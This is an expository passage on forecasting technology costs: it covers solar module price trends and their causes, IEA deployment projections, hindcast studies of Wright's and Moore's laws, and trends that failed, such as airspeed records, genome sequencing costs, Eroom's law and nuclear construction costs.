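cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield).

Yield is the share of products that pass inspection. The "other materials" include glass, frames and silver paste. Plant costs cover labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment. In the formula, plant costs per module are proportional to plant size raised to the power −0.27, so they are 46% lower in a factory ten times as large.

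The variables multiply one another, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Higher efficiency saves more money when silicon is expensive, for example, so its share of the credit would depend on whether one counted it before or after the fall in the silicon price. The method avoids this by using an average of each cost over the period, namely the change in the cost divided by the change in its logarithm. The cost of silicon went from $10.88 a watt in 1980 to $0.56 in 2001, which gives an average of $3.48. The same calculation gives $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant costs. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% and spread all three costs over more watts, so its contribution was

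(3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) × ln(13/8) = $5.99,

against a published figure of $5.96. (The difference is rounding.) The total fall over those years was $24.99 a watt, so efficiency accounts for 24% of it.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% | 14% |
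| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

No single cause produced as much as a quarter of the fall over the whole period, and Kavlak and colleagues think this may be why it was so steady. As gains from efficiency slowed, factories grew from 13 megawatts of yearly output to 1,000, and their larger scale became the main source of savings. In 1975 Moore also split the growth in chip complexity into several factors, but he could see that one was running out and saw nothing to replace it.

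The breakdown also shows how the cost could fall 27-fold even though efficiency has a ceiling. If only efficiency had changed, a watt in 2012 would have cost about $15. Some of the other variables have ceilings too, such as yield, which was already 95% in 2012 and can't pass 100%. But manufacturers can keep finding ways to use less material or cheaper material, and no law of physics sets a minimum price near the present one.

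Kavlak and colleagues then grouped the causes by the kind of activity behind them. They attribute 59% of the fall from 1980 to 2012 to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from repeating routine production. Yet learning by doing is the usual explanation for Wright's law and the reason people call it the experience curve. The grouping involves judgment. The study assigns larger wafers and lower silicon use to research, but factory workers may deserve part of the credit, in which case the 7% is too low.

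Production could matter a great deal even if practice on the factory floor mattered little, because growing sales paid for larger factories and gave companies a reason to do research. Roughly assuming that half of the research was private, the study attributes about 60% of the fall to policies that created demand for solar power, such as guaranteed payments for solar electricity. If private research contributed nothing, the share is still about a third.

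An exercise in the study shows how hard it is to predict such savings from engineering analysis. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that factories grew tenfold again, yield reached 100% and every other variable improved by 25%. Under those assumptions, the cost would fall to 44% of its 2012 level, or about $0.48 a watt. They offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, but the assumed improvements were not modest. By late 2026, export modules were selling for less than a quarter of that $0.48.

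### The silicon shortage and the prices of 2026

Solar module prices departed from their trend line for several years in the 2000s. Until then, solar manufacturers had relied on silicon wafers that chipmakers rejected, since a solar cell tolerates more impurities than a processor. Before 2000 the chip industry used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon. Around 2006 the solar industry's demand for silicon overtook the chip industry's, and there were no longer enough rejected wafers. Silicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008, and modules stopped getting cheaper even though output was growing fast.

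The high prices led silicon producers to build new plants, and the shortage ended. Purified silicon cost $36 a kilogram in 2001 and $26 in 2012, so comparing only those two years would barely show the spike. Anyone forecasting in 2008 would have had trouble telling whether the trend had broken, but knowing the cause of the shortage helped. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and the shortage came from a lack of refineries, which companies could build within a few years.

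Prices rose again in early 2026, but by less. China announced it would abolish a 9% tax rebate on exported modules from April 1. European buyers soon faced increases of up to 20% for large projects and up to 30% in some online stores, more than the lost rebate could account for. Silver, which carries current out of the cell, had also become much more expensive. An analyst explains in PV Tech's *Rising Chinese module prices will be ‘short-term’, says Rystad Energy* (2026) that some large manufacturers responded by switching to copper, although it conducts less well and degrades faster in humid conditions. He expected prices to fall again before the end of the year, and by November export prices were edging down.

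Module prices also varied widely by market that year. American buyers were paying over $0.40 a watt in December 2026, according to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026), about four times the Chinese export price. Most of that gap reflects trade policy, so Chinese export prices are a better guide to the technology than American prices.

### Hoekstra's chart

The third trend is deployment, the amount of solar capacity that the world installs each year. It owes much of its fame to a chart that Auke Hoekstra, an adviser on electric mobility at Eindhoven University of Technology, tweeted in May 2017, according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017). One line shows the actual additions, which climb steeply. The others show the projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, published by the International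 Energy Agency (IEA), from 2002 on. These lines are nearly horizontal, and each starts higher than the one before.

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised the starting point of its projection every year to match the latest data but kept the same shape, with annual additions staying at about their current level. The errors from this method grow quickly. If additions increase by 25% a year, a flat projection captures 80% of the first year's additions, 33% of the fifth year's and 11% of the tenth's.

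In the 2018 edition's central scenario, for example, yearly additions declined to 90 GW by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. When Hoekstra added that edition to his chart, he questioned whether the IEA was learning from its earlier forecasts. The IEA counted 605 GW of additions worldwide in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That is nearly seven times the scenario's figure for 2035.

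Scott Alexander used the chart in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which is about people who mistakenly expect exponential trends to level off around the time they look at them. The solar projections are an excellent example of that mistake if they were meant as predictions. The post attributes them to a "World Energy Organization", but "WEO" in the chart stands for the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*.

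The IEA's outlook presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to the agency's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025). A scenario describes what would follow from a set of starting conditions. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies and regulations already in place and is cautious about how fast new technologies can spread, according to IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. The Stated Policies Scenario adds a broader range of policies that governments have put forward. If governments then adopt further support for solar power, capacity additions can exceed the projection even if the IEA's reasoning was sound.

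This defense is reasonable for any one edition but weaker for twenty years of them, because governments kept adding support and modules kept getting cheaper. The condition behind the scenarios failed in the same direction every time, and readers who wanted a prediction needed to know that. A review of all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarized, found that their projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but much too low for solar power. The IEA's conventions thus worked tolerably well for quantities that change slowly but failed for solar power, which was growing exponentially.

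The Current Policies Scenario in the IEA's 2025 outlook again projects little growth in annual solar additions. They average 540 GW a year up to 2035, because power grids have increasing trouble absorbing solar electricity, according to pv magazine. The IEA's figures imply that the world added about 540 GW in 2024.

### The first fall in installations

Solar deployment shrank in 2026, and its growth rate was never exactly constant, although Alexander's post also states that it grows at the same rate every year. BloombergNEF lowered its 2026 forecast by a quarter over successive estimates.

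| When BloombergNEF made the forecast | Solar additions expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 753 GW |
| December 2025 | 649 GW |
| October 2026 | 584 GW |
| November 30, 2026 | 556 GW |

The first two figures come from pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025) and the newest from Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The newest estimate, 556 GW, is 15% below the 655 GW of 2025 and 14% below BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast, which had a stated margin of error of 10%. A decline would be the first in BloombergNEF's records, which go back to 2000, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). The analytics firm GlobalData, which counts differently, recorded an earlier decline in 2018.

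The IEA did better this time. In a 2025 report that it does call a forecast, it expected almost 600 GW in 2025 and then a drop to just over 500 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. It counted 605 GW for 2025, and a 15% fall would give 514 GW. One good forecast doesn't make up for two decades of low projections, and an agency that always expects a plateau will be right when one arrives. Still, anyone who took Hoekstra's chart as a reason to extend the exponential would have forecast far too much for 2026.

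The whole decline comes from China, where additions are on course to fall from 383 GW to 243 GW, while the same figures imply growth of about 15% in the rest of the world. Chinese developers used to receive fixed payments for their electricity and now have to compete in auctions. They rushed to finish projects under the old rules, installing 92 GW in May 2025 alone, so part of the fall is due to projects being finished early.

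Another part may last longer. Solar panels in the same region all produce the most power around midday, so each additional panel adds power when there is already plenty, and the midday price of electricity drops. Joule Post reports such gluts in Asia, Brazil and much of Europe. Batteries can move the surplus to the evening, but they add to the cost. The gluts are evidence from outside the data series that there is a limit, though they don't show where it lies. Forecasters who drew flat lines in 2005 or 2015 lacked such evidence. Meanwhile, Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that the disruption of oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 has made many governments keener on electricity they can produce at home.

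The IEA now forecasts about 3,600 GW of additions in the six years from 2026 to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That averages 600 GW a year, once again close to the latest yearly figure. In December 2025, BloombergNEF also forecast little growth, with annual additions rising by under 3% a year to 864 GW in 2035.

If annual additions stay level, cumulative output will take longer and longer to double, so module prices will fall more slowly each year even if Swanson's law holds. Cell efficiency would be largely unaffected, because laboratories can keep adding half a percentage point a year however many panels the world installs.

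## Testing straight-line forecasts on dozens of technologies

A straight-line forecast for solar modules correctly predicted that the price would fall, but was badly wrong about how far. We can't tell from one technology how large such errors usually are, so several groups of researchers have measured them with hindcasts. In a hindcast, researchers pick a past date, forecast using only the data available then, and compare the forecast with what happened.

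### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and offshore gas pipelines. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six rules that earlier researchers had proposed for predicting unit cost.

| Rule | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
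| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

For each technology and each possible starting year, the researchers fitted the rules to the earlier data and forecast the later years. They dropped Nordhaus's rule because it matched past data well but made large and erratic forecasting errors. The rule uses both time and cumulative production, which usually rise together, so a short series can't show how much each contributed to the fall in cost.

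The other five rules produced 37,745 errors. Nagy and colleagues measured each one as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the actual and forecast cost. The square root of this error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew roughly in a straight line, by 0.024 to 0.028 for each additional year ahead. With a starting value of 0.17 and growth of 0.025 a year, the square root reaches 0.42 at ten years. The error itself is then about 0.18, so a typical ten-year forecast missed by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5. At twenty years the factor is about 2.8.

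Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule, which attributes falling costs only to economies of scale, was slightly but significantly worse at short range. Nagy and colleagues concluded that scale explains much of the fall in costs and that accumulated experience explains some more of it. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule. Some of the best forecasts were for beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminum, which are not fast-moving technologies.

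Wright's and Moore's laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially, which makes the two nearly equivalent. RethinkX, a think tank, describes a study of a case where production didn't follow this pattern and lower costs didn't cause higher output. In that case, cumulative production accounted for about half of the fall in cost, and unidentified factors that changed with time accounted for the rest.

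### Log cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues fitted a fixed line to each series. If the latest cost is above the line, this method forecasts a sudden drop back to it within a year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead started every forecast from the latest cost. They modeled the natural logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

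The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock n is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks never fade in this model, so if a shortage pushes the cost up by 20%, every later forecast starts 20% higher.

That would have been the wrong way to treat the silicon shortage of the 2000s, because companies ended it by building refineries. But on average, the random walk gave better forecasts than the fixed line, especially over short periods.

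A forecaster who has m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average. A forecast t years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive in each of the t years and add K²·t to the variance. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that same error every year. Over t years the error is t times as large, so its variance is t² times as large. If the two sources are independent, the total is

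variance = K²·(t + t²/m).

Suppose K is 0.15, the forecast is for 10 years ahead and there are 20 years of data. The term in brackets is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The standard error is 0.15 × √15 = 0.58, and e^0.58 is about 1.8, so moving one standard error up or down means multiplying or dividing the forecast by about 1.8.

If the cost has been falling at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year, the central forecast for ten years from now is 37% of today's cost. One standard error either way gives a range from 21% to 66%, and two standard errors give 12% to 118%. Even after twenty years of steady decline, the technology could plausibly cost more in ten years than it does now.

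The formula also shows how much a longer history helps. With m = 5, the bracket for a twenty-year forecast is 20 + 400/5 = 100, and most of that comes from uncertainty about the drift. With m = 20, the bracket is 40. No amount of data can bring it below 20, because future shocks alone contribute that much.

### The correction for shocks that persist

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of data so that they could make as many forecasts as possible. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted.

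They attributed the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that one year's shock partly carries over into the next. A run of bad years then does more damage than the same number of unrelated ones. (Some autocorrelation may come from the data, since averaging prices over each year can create it.) In the corrected model the yearly change is μ + v + θ·u, where v is this year's new shock, u is last year's and θ is the share that carries over. The variance becomes

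K²·[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)·(t + t²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

If θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors well. The table uses K = 0.15 and m = 20.

| Years ahead | One standard error, θ = 0 | One standard error, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |

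Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ for each technology and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small. But the single value of 0.63 reproduced the growth of the errors over twenty horizons, which it could easily have failed to do.

Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This suggests that drifts did not change often enough for old data to make the forecasts worse. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than predicted, although few technologies had long enough records to test this.

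### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected formula to solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. Their data contained 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year and estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the estimate would have been about 1%.

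For 2026, their formula gives a central forecast of $0.22 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.04 to $1.25. The Chinese export price in November 2026 was $0.106, or about $0.076 in 2013 dollars after adjusting for roughly 40% inflation. That is about a third of the central forecast and about 1.25 standard errors below it. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast was for average selling prices and Chinese manufacturers have recently sold at a loss. American buyers pay about four times as much because of trade policy, which puts their price somewhat above the central forecast.

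The forecast therefore passes, but its range was so wide, from a twentieth of the starting price to one and a half times that price, that the actual price was unlikely to fall outside it. The central forecast was still more useful than assuming that prices would stay level.

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar deployment and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar's actual share is far below that. They had warned that they had no good error estimates for this extrapolation and that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

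### Knowing future production hardly helps

Wright's law should give better forecasts than Moore's law if the forecaster knows how much companies will produce. Lafond and colleagues tested this on historical data for 51 technologies, using the actual later production figures in the Wright's law forecasts. These forecasts were only slightly better than ones based on past costs alone.

The reason is that cumulative production grows very smoothly, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues derived that the variance of growth in cumulative production approximately equals the variance of growth in yearly production times tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate. If g is 10% a year, the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production is only about 22% of that for yearly production. Cumulative production therefore carries almost the same information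 as the date.

For solar modules, the two laws implied nearly identical cost declines, with logarithmic rates of 0.1209 and 0.1213 a year. Moore's law is simpler to use if production is likely to keep growing as before. Wright's law is useful when a government is deciding whether to speed up production, but only if production causes costs to fall, which these hindcasts can't establish.

A sharp change in production also makes forecasts based on Wright's law less certain. Suppose cumulative production has grown steadily and then starts growing twice as fast. The part of the forecast variance that comes from misjudging Wright's exponent quadruples, because the forecaster applies the exponent to twice as much growth.

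### Formulas against experts

The usual alternative to extending a line is to ask people who know the technology. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with formulas that extend past trends, using the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research center CMCC, the formulas' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The formulas' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were also much more likely to contain the actual cost.

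Yet both methods gave median forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would have pushed the errors in the same direction. In that case, the six results are closer to one observation than to six independent ones. Meng and colleagues also caution against concluding that formulas generally beat experts.

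Experts seem to be overconfident more generally. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. Experts' errors don't always go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

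*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared solar costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams that model the energy system and the economy together. On average, the projections had the cost of solar systems falling by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none had it falling by as much as 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. After ten years, a system that started at $100 would cost $77 at the average projected rate and $20 at the actual rate.

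Way and colleagues' hindcasts with Wright's law did better than the modeling teams' projections, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the hindcasts' 95% ranges. However, the hindcasts used actual deployment figures, while the modeling teams had to estimate deployment too. A fairer comparison uses a Wright's law forecast that Farmer, a co-author of the study, published with a colleague in 2010. Way and colleagues found it far more accurate for 2020 than any of the projections.

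They then used the method to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels by around 2050. They estimated a roughly 80% chance that this would be cheaper than keeping the present energy system, with an expected saving of about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%. These savings depend on the improving technologies staying on their trends for decades, and on how the forecaster applies Wright's law. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, finds that projections can differ materially even with the same cost reduction per doubling, partly depending on whether experience in one region is assumed to lower costs in another.

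### Why costs might follow a power law

Hindcasts can show that a rule works without explaining why. In 1986 John Muth proposed an explanation based on random search, and McNerney, Farmer and colleagues extended it in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009).

In a simple model, engineers try new designs at random and keep one only if it is cheaper than the current design. The possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After N attempts, the lowest cost found averages 1/(1 + N), which is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99. A success halves the cost on average, whatever the current cost, but the chance of success falls from one in ten when the cost is 0.1 to one in a hundred when it is 0.01. Each equal percentage reduction therefore takes more attempts than the last, and cost falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

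In this simple version, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. Real costs typically fall by about 20% per doubling. McNerney and colleagues got a slower decline by dividing the technology into connected components. If changing one component forces changes in two others, the engineers must draw new costs for all three and can keep them only if the total falls.

When costs are low, the chance that d random costs add up to less than the current total is proportional to that total raised to the power d. Halving the cost therefore halves the chance of another success with one component, but cuts it to an eighth with three. After N attempts, cost is proportional to N^(−1/d), so with three components each doubling of attempts reduces cost by about 21% (2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79).

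The long-run rate depends on how many components must change together, not on the total number. A component with many more connections than the rest can become a bottleneck that keeps the technology's cost level for long periods before it drops suddenly. Smooth trends are more likely if the cost is spread over many components that improve at similar rates. This fits the history of solar modules, in which no single cause produced as much as a quarter of the fall in cost.

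The match with 20% is weak evidence, because d depends on how finely an analyst divides up the design. A car's fuel system could count as one component or as dozens. The model also has no minimum cost, and it measures progress in attempts, which nobody observes. It produces Wright's law only if attempts rise in proportion to production, and Moore's law only if they grow exponentially with time. Random search can explain why a line is straight, but the pace of progress depends on how much effort people put in.

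Some later evidence supports the link between complexity and slower progress. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex and customized a technology's components were. They used the ratings to choose a range of cost reductions per doubling, based on earlier technologies. For solar power, wind power and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. So experts may be better at judging a technology's design than at predicting its future price.

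### Which technologies get into the database

All these tests depend on records that somebody chose to compile. Nagy and colleagues used whatever series were available that had at least ten years without gaps. Many of the records came from published experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for a product that isn't getting cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn that their dataset probably has a strong sample bias for this reason.

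Farmer and Lafond narrowed the selection further by starting with 66 technologies and dropping 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They applied this test to each complete record, including years that a forecaster at the starting date could not have seen. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose back to where it started could therefore fail the test, which would remove its large forecast errors from the results.

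Of the original 66 technologies, 80% were improving. Way and colleagues, by contrast, write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The hindcasts therefore support the claim that a technology improving steadily will usually keep improving at a similar rate, but they don't show that a new technology is likely to improve steadily.

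The 53 remaining technologies are also concentrated in one category. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of them as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminum. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group and end around that year.

Long series also count for more, because they allow more starting dates and longer horizons. Under Farmer and Lafond's procedure, the 79-year record for American milk yields 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a twenty-year forecast, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. When Farmer and Lafond gave each technology equal weight, the results didn't change qualitatively. They also removed half the technologies at random, many times over, with little effect. These checks show that no single product drives the results, but they can't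 show how well the method would forecast technologies that nobody recorded.

### From costs to capabilities

Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if it had a unit that stayed the same, such as a watt of solar capacity or a ton of ammonia. Even so, the units sometimes changed. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets improved greatly in quality, which a price per set leaves out. They limited their study to costs because costs are comparable across technologies.

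The closest equivalent in AI to these unit costs is the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. Capability trends instead track what people will be able to do for the first time, not how cheaply they can repeat what they can already do. The random-walk formula can be applied to any series that behaves like a random walk, including a capability measure, but the hindcasts tested it only on costs.

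Most of those costs also changed slowly by the standards of AI. Only five of the 53 fell at a logarithmic rate of more than 0.12 a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, at a rate of 0.84, or by half about every ten months. A quantity that doubles every seven months, as some AI measures do, has a rate of 1.19.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. At a rate of 0.5 a year, K is 0.40. Even before the correction for autocorrelation, a ten-year forecast from twenty years of data then has a standard error of a factor of 4.7, compared with 1.8 in the earlier example.

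## Trends that bent, broke or ran backwards

Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that weren't improving, so we can learn little from their hindcasts about how trends fail. Four well-documented trends failed in different ways. Airspeed records stopped rising. The cost of sequencing a human genome suddenly began falling much faster, then its decline slowed. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for 60 years, and in several countries nuclear reactors became more expensive as builders gained experience.

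### Airspeed records since 1976

On July 28, 1976, the American pilot Eldon Joersz flew an SR-71 Blackbird, an Air Force reconnaissance plane, at 3,529.56 km/h, or 2,194 mph. Forty years later nobody had beaten him, according to FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016). (FAI is the international federation that certifies aviation records.)

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids describes the history of the airspeed record as three or four generations of engines, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Alexander correctly gives the final speed as about 3,500 km/h but credits it to ramjets, which use the plane's own speed to compress incoming air. The official FAI entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists the SR-71's J-58 engine as a turbojet.

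The pace of progress also changed. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, reports that the record rose by 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a new record and growth jumped to 129 mph a year. Twenty years at that pace would have added 2,580 mph, more than the entire 1976 record, so growth must have slowed well before it stopped.

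Alexander thinks it stopped because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster. He cites no evidence, but the explanation is plausible. Lockheed built only 32 Blackbirds, and the Air Force retired them in 1998. Armed forces could also deliver weapons much faster by missile. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists the Soviet R-7 of 1957, which could cross the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots, roughly five times the SR-71's speed.

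### The cost of sequencing a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks what the sequencing centers it funds spend to read a human genome, and plots it against a hypothetical cost that halves every two years, as in Moore's Law. Actual costs stayed fairly close to that line until January 2008, then dropped far below it. That was when the centers switched from Sanger sequencing, which reads a small number of DNA fragments at a time, to machines that read millions in parallel.

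The table uses NHGRI figures reported in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, in Physics Today and by the think tank ITIF (2018).

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | $95 million | $40,000 | 10 months |
| 2010–2016 | $40,000 | $1,500 | 15 months |
| 2016–2022 | $1,500 | $500 | 3.8 years |

The top row averages two very different periods. If the cost had followed Moore's Law until January 2008, it would have been about $10.6 million by then, and it would have had to halve every four months to reach $40,000 by September 2010. After 2016 the cost fell more slowly than Moore's Law. NHGRI's latest data file is from 2022.

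Forecasts of genome sequencing costs made in 2001 and 2010 would have missed in opposite directions. A forecaster in 2001 who assumed that costs would follow Moore's Law would have expected a genome to cost about $70,000 in 2022, about 140 times the actual figure. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the average pace of decline since 2001 would have expected about $2, or 1/250 of the actual figure. A speaker from the field was also too optimistic in 2010, predicting in a talk covered by Physics Today that a genome would cost $1,000 within a couple of years. It still cost $1,500 in 2016.

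### Drugs per billion dollars

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold over 60 years. They called this Eroom's Law, "Moore" spelled backwards.

The average cost of developing a new drug, including the cost of failures, had risen to $2.17 billion by 2010, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The blog extends this rise in costs to 2329, when one drug would cost more than the world's economic output, and calls the extrapolation ludicrous.

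*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a summary of the 2012 paper, highlights three causes. A new drug has to improve on existing ones, so every success makes the next one harder. Regulators have become stricter. Companies have also come to rely on screening for molecules that act on a single biological target, although they only partly understand the diseases.

Moore's Law tracks output, while Eroom's Law tracks output divided by spending, so the two aren't opposites despite their names. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in chips halved about once a decade, nearly as fast as in drug research, though the two measures aren't identical. A chart of chip progress per researcher would therefore also slope steeply downward.

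Cheaper tools didn't prevent the decline. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell contrasts it with the progress in DNA sequencing. Between 2001 and 2010, the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 2,000-fold, while the number of drugs per dollar kept falling. Exponential progress in one input may do little for the final product if something else is holding it back.

The decline ended after 60 years, at about the time the trend became famous. Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had reached its low around 2010 and had risen somewhat since. A forecaster who extended the line from 2010 would have expected the number to halve again by 2019.

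### Nuclear reactors that cost more with experience

*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that the construction costs of France's nuclear reactors rose substantially, even after inflation, and called this "negative learning". France should have been an ideal place for Wright's law, because one state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 reactors in a few standard designs, under stable regulation and with little effective public opposition. The table gives the best estimates from Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012).

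| Series | Reactors | Years of construction | Average time to build | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 months | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 months | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 months | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 months | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 months | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 |

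Going from 6 reactors to 58 takes about 3.3 doublings. The cost rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7, or roughly 28% to 36% per doubling. If it had fallen by 20% per doubling, as solar modules did under Swanson's law, the last reactors would have cost about half as much as the first.

Grubler mainly blames changes in design. EDF moved to larger reactors, then replaced parts of the tested American design with French ones, and finally built the N4, an entirely new French design. It also stretched out construction after 1981, because it had ordered more reactors than the country needed. Grubler thinks better safety features explain little of the increase.

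He had to infer each reactor's cost from EDF's yearly investment totals. In 2012 the French national audit office published costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* to calculate that the last pair cost only 1.5 times as much per megawatt as the first. That result depends on the choice of endpoint, since the second-to-last pair cost twice as much as the first.

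Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found some learning among similar reactors. In their model, the cost of a new French reactor is 1.2% higher for each reactor built before it, but 0.5% lower for each earlier one in the same size class and 0.6% lower for each earlier one of the same type. An earlier reactor of the same type counts towards all three effects, which almost cancel out. If the model is right, repeating a design kept its cost roughly level.

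Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. Adding that back raises the total by about 14%, but it makes the trend steeper only if the later reactors account for more than their share of the missing costs. They also object to leaving out interest, which matters more for the trend because interest builds up during construction and the N4 reactors took twice as long to build as the first series.

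In the United States the increase was much larger. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Costs rose for all four standard designs it examined separately, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Indirect costs such as engineering and supervision accounted for 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Regulation contributed, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered design changes halfway through construction (*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, 2026).

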